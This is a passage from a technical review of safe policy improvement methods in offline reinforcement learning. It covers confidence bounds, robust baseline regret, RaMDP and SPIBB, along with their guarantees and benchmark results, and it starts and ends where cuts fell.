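where v̂ is the self-normalised estimate and any negative quantity counts as zero. The margin ε is large when a few records hold most of the total weight. The factor B is 1 when the candidate and the behaviour policy are identical and falls as they diverge. The program finds both by simulation, redrawing actions for the logged situations from the known behaviour policy. There is no clipping level to choose.

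Kuzborskij and colleagues tested their bound by using it to select among three policies, one of which was close to ideal by construction. On artificial data with 5,000 records, it picked the best policy in all ten runs, for an average reward of 1.00. Selecting by the highest doubly robust estimate, with no confidence bound, gave 0.90, and a smoothed variant of the clipped bound gave 0.71. On each of eight real data sets, selecting by their bound gave an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91, while selecting by the doubly robust estimate gave between 0.21 and 0.91. This is good evidence for choosing by a lower bound rather than an estimate. With N candidates, the correction for multiple tests adds only ln N to x.

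The self-normalised bound was tighter than the other bounds tested that hold for any sample size, at least for δ up to 0.1. But those bounds used a smoothing constant that depended only on the size of the log, whereas the 2015 method tunes its clipping level to the data. In the two-action example with 1,000 records, the self-normalised bound is zero and the clipped bound is 0.10. With 10,000 records, they are about 0.28 and 0.45. Since the self-normalised bound isn't always tighter, a company could reasonably compute both, at δ/2 each, and use the higher.

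The proof also assumes that in every situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. All of the tests were classification tasks, which meet this assumption because only one label is correct. The assumption fails in advertising, where most visitors would click on nothing. It also fails in the two-action example, so the figures above only indicate the bound's width. Kuzborskij and colleagues leave sequences of decisions, such as repeated visits by the same person, to future work.

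## Comparing both policies under the same uncertain model

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow estimate a model of the environment from the log, calculate how wrong it could be about each action in each state, and look for a policy that does at least as well as the incumbent in every model that remains plausible. Such a policy can follow the incumbent in some states and depart from it in others, whereas a held-out test accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole.

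The "baseline regret" in the title is the incumbent's value minus the new policy's value in the same model. It is "robust" because the method chooses the policy that minimizes the largest regret across all plausible models.

### The set of plausible models

The estimated transition probabilities are frequencies. If the log contains action a in state s 40 times, and 10 of those records led to state s′, the estimate T̂(s′ | s, a) is 0.25. An error bound e(s, a) limits how far the true probabilities may be from the estimates, added up over all possible next states:

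Σₛ′ | T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a) | ≤ e(s, a)

The uncertainty set contains every model that satisfies this inequality for all states and actions. The sum cannot exceed 2, so a bound of 2 or more rules out no models. Petrik and colleagues assume for simplicity that the rewards are known.

The bounds can come from knowledge of the system or from N(s, a), the number of times the log contains action a in state s. With |S| states and |A| actions, Petrik and colleagues use

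e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

and the true model is then in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. All the bounds hold at once, so an analyst can compare any number of policies on the same log without a held-out set or a correction for multiple tests. The analyst also doesn't need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. But like other methods that model the environment, this one needs the recorded states to be complete.

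The bounds are wide. With 36 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, an action with 16 records in a state has a bound of just over 2, which is too large to rule anything out. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires about 6,600 records of that action in that state.

### Two ways to compare the policies

Write V(π, M) for the value of policy π in model M. One way to compare the policies is to evaluate each of them separately and require that

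min over M of V(candidate, M) ≥ max over M of V(incumbent, M)

The other is to evaluate both in the same model and require that

min over M of [ V(candidate, M) − V(incumbent, M) ] ≥ 0

The separate test is stricter because it evaluates the candidate under its least favourable model and the incumbent under its most favourable one, although only one model can be true. Petrik and colleagues call this the standard approach and cite Thomas and colleagues' work as an example. The example is a little unfair, because Thomas and colleagues' experiments compared the candidate's lower bound with a plain estimate of the incumbent's value.

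In the two-action example, suppose the log leaves A's success rate somewhere between 0.47 and 0.53, and B's between 0.42 and 0.70.

| Policy under test | Its worst value | Incumbent's best value | Gap in the separate test | Worst difference in the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 5% of the time (the incumbent) | 0.47 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0 |
| B 25% of the time | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| B always | 0.42 | 0.54 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

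The separate test rejects the incumbent as a replacement for itself whenever the incumbent's value varies within the uncertainty set, because its worst value is below its best. The same-model test gives a difference of exactly zero. The same-model test helps most with small changes, where the two policies share most of their uncertainty. An organisation that tolerates ζ = 0.03 could raise B to 25% under the same-model test but not under the separate one. For a full switch to B, the two tests give nearly the same result.

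The gap can be much larger over several steps. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the candidate earns 1 more than the incumbent at the first step, where the model is precise. Both policies then reach the same uncertain state and take the same action, which is worth either +10 or −10. The candidate's total is therefore 11 or −9, and the incumbent's is 10 or −10. The candidate is better by 1 in both cases, but the separate test rejects it because its worst total, −9, is below the incumbent's best, 10.

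### Why the best policy may be random

Petrik and colleagues also show that the policy with the largest guaranteed gain may have to choose between actions at random. Their example has two plausible models, or scenarios. In scenario 1, the first action leads to a further choice between rewards of 2 and 3. In scenario 2, the first action gives a reward of 1. The second action gives 2 in both scenarios. The incumbent takes the first action and, in scenario 1, then picks the reward of 2. The other policies in this table pick the reward of 3 if they reach that choice.

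| Policy | Value in scenario 1 | Value in scenario 2 | Gain in scenario 1 | Gain in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first action | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the second action | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each deterministic policy gains nothing in one of the scenarios, so neither guarantees an improvement. A policy that takes each action with probability 1/2 gains 1/2 in both. If a policy takes the first action with probability p, it gains p in scenario 1 and 1 − p in scenario 2, and the smaller of these gains is largest at p = 1/2.

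The separate test rejects the mixture because the mixture's worst value, 1.5, is below the incumbent's best value, 2. The usual robust method, which maximises the worst value, would instead pick the second action, whose worst value of 2 only ties with the incumbent's best. Petrik and colleagues' version of the separate test requires a strictly higher value, so the organisation would keep the incumbent and forgo a guaranteed gain.

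A random policy may be awkward to use where people expect similar cases to get the same decision, but it keeps producing records of both actions, which would soon show which scenario is true.

### What the exact solution guarantees

The exact method returns the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the incumbent. The incumbent's gain over itself is zero in every model, so the returned policy's worst-case gain is at least zero. If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the returned policy is at least as good as the incumbent, which meets the safety condition with ζ = 0.

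The method may still miss some of the possible improvement. Petrik and colleagues prove that the returned policy's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × (ē_optimal + ē_incumbent)

and never more than the incumbent's own shortfall. R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. The two ē terms are average error bounds, one over the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit and one over those that the incumbent visits. The log can therefore be thin elsewhere. If an analyst simply trusts the estimated model and optimises in it, the corresponding formula contains the largest error bound anywhere, and the resulting policy may be worse than the incumbent.

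However, the formula is very loose. With γ = 0.95 the multiplier is 760 R_max, but no two policies can differ in value by more than 40 R_max, so the formula is informative only if the two averages sum to less than about 0.053. Reaching that threshold in the 36-state case would take around 95,000 records of each relevant action in each relevant state.

The exact problem is also NP-hard. A fast method for solving every instance would give fast methods for a large class of difficult problems, and nobody has found one. Even checking a single candidate policy is NP-hard.

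Finding one policy's worst value is much easier than finding the worst difference between two policies. For one policy, a program can work state by state and always choose the transition probabilities that lead to the lowest value. This method doesn't work for a difference because the same probabilities apply to both policies wherever they take the same action, so making a later state worse lowers both values. Whether the difference grows or shrinks depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the probabilities in other states.

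Petrik and colleagues prove the result by translating logical formulas into problems of this kind. The transitions stand for assignments of "true" and "false", and the difference reaches its lowest possible value only if the assignments make the formula true. A peer reviewer of *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* pointed out that the difficulty depends on how one describes the uncertainty set. If the set is a short list of models, such as the two scenarios above, a program can compute the difference in each one.

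### Treating the incumbent's transitions as known

One special case is easy. If the analyst knows the transition probabilities for all of the incumbent's actions exactly, the incumbent has the same value in every plausible model. Maximising the worst difference is then the same as maximising the new policy's worst value, which a program can do in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm treats every problem as if it were this one:

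1. For the action that the incumbent takes in each state, set the error bound to zero.
2. For every other action, keep the error bound from the log.
3. Return the policy with the highest worst value over this smaller set of models.

The algorithm changes the incumbent's action in a state only if an alternative looks better even in its worst case. If the alternatives have wide error bounds, their worst-case values are low, so the algorithm keeps the incumbent's action.

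Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the incumbent's errors. The incumbent often produced the log, so its actions have the most records. Model errors also often affect both policies similarly, so they partly cancel when the policies are compared.

The smaller set may not contain the true model, though, so the safety guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the incumbent's action in some state succeeds half the time, but the log came from another policy, which tried that action only four times and succeeded once. A second action succeeded in 450 of 1,000 trials. The algorithm treats the incumbent action's observed success rate of 25% as exact. The second action's worst plausible rate is higher, at about 39%, so the algorithm switches to it, and the success rate probably falls from 50% to about 45%. An action that succeeds half the time has a 31% chance of succeeding at most once in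 four trials.

Laroche and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the algorithm offers no protection if the incumbent gives every action some probability in every state. Every action is then one of the incumbent's actions, so all the error bounds become zero and the algorithm just optimises in the estimated model. This was the case in all their experiments. A fully deterministic incumbent avoids the problem, but its own log contains no records of the alternatives. The algorithm therefore suits a fairly narrow case, in which a deterministic incumbent produced most of the log and something else occasionally took other actions.

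An analyst could restore the guarantee by checking the resulting policy against the full uncertainty set. But the same-model check is NP-hard, so the practical option is the separate test that Petrik and colleagues set out to improve on. Laroche and colleagues report that the safety test failed consistently in their experiments. When they applied it to the ordinary robust method on a 25-state grid, it returned the incumbent for every log of fewer than 50,000 episodes. They left the approximate algorithm out of their benchmarks for these reasons, and because it was too slow to run often enough to measure its safety.

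These objections are strong, but they apply to the approximation and the separate test, not to comparing both policies in the same model.

### Penalising rarely recorded actions

Petrik and colleagues also propose a simpler method, the reward-adjusted Markov decision process, or RaMDP. It keeps the estimated transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty from each reward:

adjusted r(s, a) = r(s, a) − [γR_max / (1 − γ)] × e(s, a)

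Actions with few records have wide error bounds, so they receive large penalties. Any standard solver can then find the best policy in the adjusted model. If the true model satisfies the error bounds, no policy's value in the adjusted model exceeds its true value. The method adopts the new policy if its adjusted value is higher than the incumbent's best value in the uncertainty set, and otherwise keeps the incumbent.

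RaMDP takes less computation than the robust method but is even more cautious. Its penalty is as large as if all the misplaced probability moved from the best conceivable state to the worst. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the penalty is 19 times the error bound. In the 36-state case, an action must be recorded about 24,000 times in a state before its penalty falls to 1, the largest possible single-step reward.

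Laroche and colleagues calculated that the penalty in their test problems should be about 100/√N. After trying many values, they used 0.003/√N, which is about 33,000 times smaller, and they reported results without the safety test. Their version of RaMDP therefore has no guarantee. Its average results on the grid were good, but some of its policies were very bad.

### Tests on a customer grid and a battery

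On two simulated problems, Petrik and colleagues compared the approximate algorithm with the robust method, which uses the separate test, and with simply optimising in the estimated model. They also tested RaMDP on the first problem.

The first is a grid with 12 columns and three rows, loosely based on customers using a website. The columns are stages of the interaction, with rewards from −3 to 5, and the rows are customer states such as satisfaction. Moving left or right fails 90%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the row, and a failure sends the customer to a random column. Moving up or down changes the row, but also sends the customer to a random column. The incumbent is the policy that would be optimal if the rows didn't matter, so it never moves up or down to reach a row where its actions would work more often.

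A policy that chose actions at random collected up to 3,000 transitions. The approximate algorithm reliably produced policies at least as good as the incumbent, and with small logs it did much better than the other methods. Optimising in the estimated model sometimes gave a policy much worse than the incumbent, and RaMDP was extremely conservative. The results, averaged over 40 runs, are plotted as curves on a scale from a 20% loss to a 40% gain.

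This is encouraging, but it supports the algorithm less than it seems to. A random policy produced the log, so the incumbent's actions had no more records than the others, and the first reason for ignoring their errors does not apply. The published formula's error bounds also seem too wide for any alternative to beat the incumbent's action. If 3,000 records are spread evenly over 144 state-action pairs, each pair has about 21, and the formula gives a bound of about 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. The experiments may have used tighter bounds.

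In the second problem, the owner of a battery decides in each period how much energy to buy or sell. The state is the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price. The physics of the battery is known, so the only uncertainty is how the price moves among 10 levels. Petrik and colleagues built a realistic incumbent by solving the problem with three price levels instead of 10. Low prices were more common in the data, so the model's estimates were least certain for high ones.

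With logs of roughly 1,000 to 5,500 samples, the approximate algorithm did best in most cases. The robust method did about as well as optimising in the estimated model. But each result averages only five runs, and if the chart's percentage scale is correct, all the differences are less than one percent.

The battery problem is also easier than most decisions about replacing a policy. The owner's trades don't affect the price, so every price record is equally informative about every action, and the incumbent's actions leave no gaps in the log's coverage. This also makes the approximation odd here, because it treats the next price as predictable if the owner follows the incumbent and uncertain otherwise. One reviewer questioned this assumption. In effect, the approximation penalizes departures from the incumbent at prices with few records, which may be useful even though the reasoning behind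 it is wrong for this problem.

### Later uses of the same comparison

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the same-model comparison to neural networks. Its method, ARMOR, trains a policy and a model of the environment against each other. It updates the model to make the policy's gain over the incumbent as small as the log allows, and updates the policy to increase that gain.

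The resulting policy is provably at least as good as the incumbent if the set of allowed models contains the true one, even when the log doesn't cover the incumbent's actions. In an example with five cells in a row, the log contains only moves to the left, towards a reward of 0.1, while the incumbent moves right, towards a reward of 1 that is missing from the log. Some models that fit the log include that reward, so a policy must copy the incumbent to at least match it in every model that fits the log. The proof assumes an exact solution, but the practical version replaces the limit on the models with a penalty and solves the problem approximately.

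The comparison can also help when the log omits something that influenced the choice of action. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider single decisions and assume that unrecorded factors change the odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ. One of their two methods chooses the policy with the largest improvement over the incumbent in the worst case this assumption allows. If nothing else restricts the policy, the chosen policy departs from the incumbent's decision only where the sign of the treatment's effect is certain.

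For the clerk in the earlier example, who offered B more often in easy cases, Λ would have to be at least 2.3. An analyst who chose that value and had a large log would correctly keep A. Analysts can't determine the right Λ from the log alone, but Jin and colleagues suggest measuring how much each recorded factor changes the odds of treatment and assuming that the unrecorded ones have an effect of similar size.

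## Keeping the existing policy wherever data are thin

Comparing a new policy with the incumbent in every plausible model is sound, but the exact computation is NP-hard. Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, makes the problem easy by considering only policies that copy the incumbent on actions with too few records. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the incumbent, not the resampling method that Thomas and colleagues used for confidence bounds. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) describes SPIBB as one of the most commonly used methods for safe policy improvement.

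### The count threshold and the update

The user chooses a threshold, written N∧. The program counts how often the log contains each action in each state, and puts every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records into a set of rare pairs. It estimates a model from the log and then, starting from the incumbent, repeats two steps until the policy stops changing:

1. Compute the current policy's action-values in the estimated model.
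2. In each state, copy the incumbent's probability for every rare action. Add up the incumbent's probabilities for the other actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest action-value.

Laroche and colleagues prove that this method finds the policy that performs best in the estimated model among all those that copy the incumbent on rare state-action pairs. It takes about as long as optimising without the constraint.

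They illustrate one update with a state that has four actions. The record counts below are added for illustration, with N∧ = 10.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Incumbent | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (rare) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 7 (rare) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Actions 1 and 4 keep their probabilities. The incumbent takes action 2 or 3 with a total probability of 0.7, and SPIBB assigns all of it to action 3. The estimated value of the state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. Without the constraint, the program would always take action 4, whose estimated value of 4 is based on seven records.

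Suppose those seven records overstate action 4's value by chance, and it is really worth 0. The unconstrained policy then gets 0, the incumbent 1.8 and SPIBB 2.2. SPIBB's advantage over the incumbent is 0.4 whatever actions 1 and 4 are worth, because SPIBB takes each of them as often as the incumbent does.

An equivalent way to carry out the finished policy is to let the incumbent choose an action, keep it if it is rarely recorded in that state, and otherwise replace it with the best well-recorded action. SPIBB therefore changes nothing in a state with fewer than two well-recorded actions. If a deterministic incumbent produced the whole log, SPIBB returns the incumbent.

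The threshold is based only on the number of records, so it does not test whether the differences between well-recorded actions are real. In the earlier example with 950 records of A and 50 of B, SPIBB with N∧ = 10 would switch to always picking B, although the lower confidence bound on the gain was negative. If B's true success rate were 45% against A's 50%, B would still look better in about a quarter of logs this size. With N∧ = 51, SPIBB would keep the incumbent, so the protection depends heavily on how the user sets the threshold.

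### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues prove that the new policy meets the safety condition with

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ) − G

V_max is the largest total discounted reward, in absolute value, that any policy could collect. G, the estimated gain, is the new policy's value minus the incumbent's, both computed in the estimated model.

The square root is essentially Petrik and colleagues' error bound for an action with N∧ records. The logarithm contains |S| and |A| because the bound must hold for every state and action at once, and 2^|S| because it must hold for every possible set of next states. If the square root equals ε, a policy's estimated value can be off by at most 2εV_max / (1 − γ), since small errors accumulate over many steps. Comparing two policies doubles the constant to 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a sharper proof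 would halve it.

The estimated gain, G, offsets the possible loss. It is never negative, because the incumbent is one of the policies the program may return. If the first part of the formula is 0.10 and the new policy looks better by 0.04, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.06. If the new policy looks better by 0.15, ζ is −0.05, and the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.05. The user learns ζ only after choosing N∧ and δ and running the program. A higher threshold N∧ shrinks the first part, but it also classifies more pairs as rare, which reduces the possible gain.

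The formula doesn't include errors on rare pairs. Those errors dominate the bound for unconstrained optimisation, which was uninformative in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. Their proof avoids depending on them by treating each well-recorded action, together with any rare actions that follow it, as one long action. The new policy will take those rare actions at the same rate as the incumbent did when it produced the log. The log therefore contains at least N∧ examples of how the long action turns out, even if each rare action within it occurs only once or twice.

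The thresholds needed to make the formula useful are too large to be practical, so Laroche and colleagues set N∧ by hand, at values such as 10 or 20. On their 25-state grid, with N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first part of the formula is about 128, although no policy's value there can exceed 1. Their experiments therefore provide evidence about how the algorithm behaves, but little about the theorem.

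### A variant that may only reduce rare actions

Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed variant, which can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. In each state, it considers the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. Rare actions keep their probability under the incumbent policy until it reaches the first well-recorded action, which gets all the remaining probability. Any later actions get zero. In the four-action example, action 4 keeps 0.2, action 3 gets 0.8, and action 1 gets zero.

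This variant has no safety guarantee, because it drops actions based on very few records. Suppose action 1's three records happened to show low rewards and its true value is 10. The relaxed variant then gets 3.2, less than the incumbent's 3.5, while strict SPIBB gets 3.9.

In most of the experiments, the relaxed variant was nevertheless better on average and safer than the strict version. Laroche and colleagues' explanation is that a reasonable existing policy tends to take better-than-average actions. If the policy rarely takes an action, that is weak evidence against the action, and the relaxed variant uses this evidence.

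*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) reports a similar pattern on two benchmarks, where a heuristic with no guarantee had the best average and the best worst-case results of all the SPIBB algorithms compared.

One drawback of the relaxed variant is that it stops collecting data on the actions it drops. Strict SPIBB keeps taking those actions at the old rate, so their counts may pass the threshold in a later log. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that the strict version may be better for an organisation that retrains repeatedly.

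### Results on a five-by-five grid

The first test was a grid of 25 squares, in which a program starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. With γ = 0.95, the existing policy had a value of 0.4, equivalent to reaching the goal in about 18 steps, and the best possible policy had a value of 0.6, equivalent to about 10 steps.

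Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times for logs of 10 to 10,000 episodes. Each time, they generated a new log, trained a policy with each method and calculated each policy's true value. They report the average value and the 1%-CVaR, which is the average over the worst 1% of runs. The 1%-CVaR matters more here because an organisation usually has only one log and can't average over many.

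Unconstrained optimisation in the estimated model beat the existing policy on average but often produced terrible policies, sometimes even with very large logs. The existing policy took some actions so rarely that even a large log contained them only once or twice. If the only logged instance of an action happened to slip towards the goal, the estimated model treats the action as certain to lead there. Microsoft's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* compares this to programs exploiting glitches in video games, except that here the glitches come from blind spots in the data.

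More data sometimes made these results worse, probably because the learner gave actions with no records the lowest possible value and so avoided them, while a single lucky record could make an action look excellent.

The relaxed variant had one of the two best averages, and its worst 1% of runs still beat the incumbent. Strict SPIBB was slightly behind on both measures, and fell below the incumbent only with a low threshold and logs of 10 episodes. RaMDP, Petrik and colleagues' penalty method, had the other top average but was less safe and much harder to tune. Its penalty constant worked well at 0.003, but at 0.002 the method behaved almost like unconstrained optimisation, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. SPIBB was safe over a wide range of thresholds, which matters because an organisation with only a log can't try several settings in the true environment and keep the best.

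Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues reran the grid and two other problems in *More for Less* (2023), with 1,000 repetitions for each log size. Unconstrained optimisation was again unreliable on all three, with worst-case results well below those of the existing policy for several log sizes.

The comparison with High Confidence Policy Improvement, Thomas and colleagues' held-out test, is harder to interpret. Laroche and colleagues used the t-test version, tried ten values of δ from 0.1 to 1, and chose 0.9 as the best compromise between average and worst-case results. The method was close to safe on the grid at that setting, but δ = 0.9 gives almost no protection because the "lower bound" is then about 1.28 standard errors above the estimate, which favours candidates with noisy estimates. They also computed the bound for eleven mixtures of the candidate and the incumbent and returned the one with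 the highest bound, whereas the original guarantee depends on testing only one candidate. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the original method works at a δ that a cautious organisation would choose.

### Logs from another policy

SPIBB's theorem requires that the incumbent produced the log. To see why, suppose the incumbent chooses between left and right with equal probability. Going left succeeds half the time. Going right leads to a second state, where the incumbent always takes action C, which succeeds 20% of the time. The incumbent's overall success rate is therefore 35%.

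If the incumbent produced the log, every record of going right is followed by a record of C, so the two estimates are about equally reliable. But another policy might have gone right 100 times and tried C only once, successfully. SPIBB would correctly copy the incumbent's choice of C, but it would also estimate that C always succeeds. It would therefore always go right, which lowers the success rate from 35% to 20%. Copying the incumbent's action prevents a worse choice in that state, but a wrong estimate of the action's value can still affect earlier choices.

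Laroche and colleagues tested this by repeating the grid experiment with logs from a policy that moved at random. Both versions of SPIBB still did clearly better than the other methods, but they were no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 episodes or fewer. Strict SPIBB now did slightly better than the relaxed variant, which fits the explanation above, because when actions are chosen at random, rarity is no longer evidence that an action is bad. Unconstrained optimisation also improved a lot and became safe at 100 episodes, because a random policy tries every action fairly often.

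These results suggest that SPIBB can work with logs from a different policy if that policy covers the problem well. But a random policy on a small grid is close to the best case. A log from an older policy that avoided the incumbent's usual actions would be a harder test.

### Random problems with weak and strong incumbents

How much SPIBB helps depends on the quality of the incumbent. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with 50 states (25 according to the paper's appendix) and four actions, each leading to one of four next states. They also generated the incumbents, whose values ranged from 10% to 90% of the way from a random policy's value to the optimal policy's. On their scale, 0 is the incumbent's value and 1 is the optimal policy's.

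With the weakest existing policies, SPIBB was too cautious when logs were small. Unconstrained optimisation and RaMDP did better, both on average and in the worst runs, and SPIBB caught up only with larger logs. Copying a nearly random policy offers little protection, and almost any learned policy will improve on it.

With the strongest incumbents, the averages were close, but the worst 1% of runs differed greatly. Laroche and colleagues judged only the two SPIBB algorithms safe. They add that a score of −0.5 is still good in this setting, which is reasonable because a strong incumbent is so near the optimum that −0.5 is a loss of only 5% of the distance between random and optimal. Their other defence, that the theorem predicts such a loss, is weaker. With 50 states and N∧ = 10, the theorem's bound on the loss exceeds 200 on problems where values lie between 0 and 1, so almost any result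 would be consistent with it. With a higher threshold, the relaxed variant was completely safe with these incumbents and still found some improvements.

Most organisations considering a switch probably have an existing policy that is closer to strong than weak, since people have usually spent years adjusting it. But an organisation that suspects its policy is poor has less reason to use SPIBB.

### A helicopter task with a neural network

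When states have continuous features, counting records doesn't work because no state occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues' SPIBB-DQN adapts the method to such states. DQN, or deep Q-network, trains a neural network to predict action-values. For each logged transition, the training target is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Ordinary DQN values the next state by its best action. SPIBB-DQN uses a weighted average of the action-values, in which rarely recorded actions keep the incumbent's probabilities and the best well-recorded action gets the remaining probability.

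To decide which actions are rare, the program adds up similar records. A record of the same action in a state at distance d counts as 1 − d, or as nothing if d is greater than 1. This works only if the action has similar effects in nearby states. Engelen and colleagues use a stricter rule for problems with a finite number of states. Their method combines the records of several state-action pairs only if the user knows that the pairs have the same transition probabilities, for instance because the ice on a grid is equally slippery everywhere. The safety guarantee still holds, and fewer pairs fall back on the existing policy.

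In the helicopter task, a program controls thrust in two directions and tries to leave a square area as near as possible to one corner. The final reward is between −1 and 10, and flying too fast ends the episode with a reward of −1. The existing policy was a partly trained DQN that chose its actions with some randomness. For each setting, Laroche and colleagues generated 20 logs and trained 15 policies on each.

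With logs of 10,000 transitions, ordinary DQN averaged about −0.5, and the worst tenth of its policies received the lowest possible reward. Simão and colleagues later measured the incumbent's average on this task as 2.27. SPIBB-DQN beat the incumbent on average with any threshold of 1 or more, and its worst tenth also did better than the incumbent's with thresholds of at least 8. Policies trained with ordinary DQN on the same 10,000 transitions also differed greatly depending on the random numbers used in training.

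SPIBB-DQN was most useful when the environment was noisy. As Laroche and colleagues reduced the noise, the existing policy improved quickly, which left less to gain. No theorem covers the neural-network version. Laroche and colleagues do prove that its training targets lead to the same policy as ordinary SPIBB when the number of states is finite, but the proof does not account for errors in the network or in the similarity counts.

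The original comparison was probably unfair to RaMDP. Laroche and colleagues tried penalty constants up to 0.1 on this task and found that none worked. Simão and colleagues used a constant of 1 with a log of the same size, and RaMDP averaged 3.16, well above the existing policy.

### When nobody knows the incumbent's probabilities

When the deployed policy's action probabilities are unknown, Simão and colleagues estimate them from the log. If a state appears 40 times in the log and the policy took a given action in 10 of those cases, the estimated probability of that action is 0.25. In a state with no records, they assign every action the same probability.

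They prove that the safety condition then holds with a larger permitted loss:

ζ + [2R_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (3 · |S| · |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where n is the number of episodes, R_max is the largest reward in one step, and the probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The added term covers the difference in value between the true incumbent and its estimate. No choice of threshold can reduce it. As Simão and colleagues point out, someone could otherwise take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a safe improvement on that policy. The term depends on the number of episodes rather than transitions, because the transitions within an episode depend on each other.

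This bound is loose as well. With 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the added term is still about 16 after 2,000 episodes. The proof also applies the original guarantee as if the estimated incumbent had produced the log, with only an informal justification.

The experimental results are more encouraging. In experiments repeated 250,000 times on random 50-state problems with strong incumbents, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated incumbent than with the true one. When logs were very small, its bad runs were worse with the estimated incumbent, but this difference had nearly disappeared by about 100 episodes.

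For the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues estimated the incumbent both with a neural network trained to predict the logged actions and with similarity counts. They generated 1,000 logs of each size. In the table, "better" means above the true incumbent's average of 2.27, and the last column shows the level that 99% of policies exceeded.

| Method | Better, 3,000 transitions | Average | Better, 10,000 transitions | Average | 1% quantile |
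|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true incumbent | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, neural-network estimate | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB, count estimate | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

An organisation with δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0 needs a figure of at least 95%. With 10,000 transitions, SPIBB reached it using either the true incumbent or the neural-network estimate. With 3,000, no method in the table reached it, and SPIBB with an estimated incumbent performed about as well as the incumbent itself. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduced a soft variant that replaces the cut-off with a limit on uncertain changes. The variant did better on this task, but its original form is not provably safe.

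The estimated incumbents were poor policies, averaging only 1.88 and 1.26 with 10,000 transitions. SPIBB usually improved on the true incumbent even though it fell back on a poor estimate of it. However, Simão and colleagues chose the thresholds after a search that tested policies in the simulator, which an organisation with only a log could not do.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* reports a less optimistic result: on a ten-by-ten grid, SPIBB's worst results became clearly worse when it had to estimate the incumbent. The incumbent was optimal except in a few states, where it took the worst action 90% of the time, and the logs had between 10 and 500 episodes. The alternative method never has to imitate the incumbent, because it leaves uncertain decisions to the incumbent itself.

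SPIBB can partly do the same if the people whose decisions form the existing policy are still making them. A doctor could choose a treatment as usual, and the program would replace it only if the log contains that treatment often enough for similar patients. This reproduces the SPIBB policy without knowing how likely the doctor is to choose each treatment. The program would still need to estimate those probabilities during training to work out which replacement is best.

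### When the incumbent is a poor fallback

SPIBB assumes that the incumbent is acceptable wherever data are thin. If the incumbent occasionally takes a dangerous action, strict SPIBB will copy it because it is rare. Galesloot and colleagues remove some actions before running SPIBB. From the log, they calculate a range for each transition probability. For each action, they then find the lowest probability, within those ranges, of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one, and remove the action if that probability is too low. This requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On four benchmarks, this step prevented unsafe policies in most cases. It also usually improved average and worst-case results, particularly with small logs.

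The incumbent's randomness can also be useful. If the recorded states omit something important, a policy that always takes the same action in the same recorded state may get stuck, while a random one eventually gets through. SPIBB gives all the free probability to one action, so it removes more randomness as the log grows. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) found a case with incomplete states in which SPIBB, given plenty of data, settled on a policy worse than the incumbent. Giving the new policy more memory of past observations fixed this, because it could then distinguish situations that had looked identical, but raising the threshold was not enough.

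## How much data the guarantees need on a small benchmark

Laroche and colleagues set SPIBB's threshold by hand because their theorem requires far more records than any realistic log contains. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Philipp Scholl and colleagues calculated how many records it requires for a task with only 25 states and five actions. They also found and fixed a gap in the safety proof of SPIBB's best-known variant.

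### A budget for departures from the incumbent

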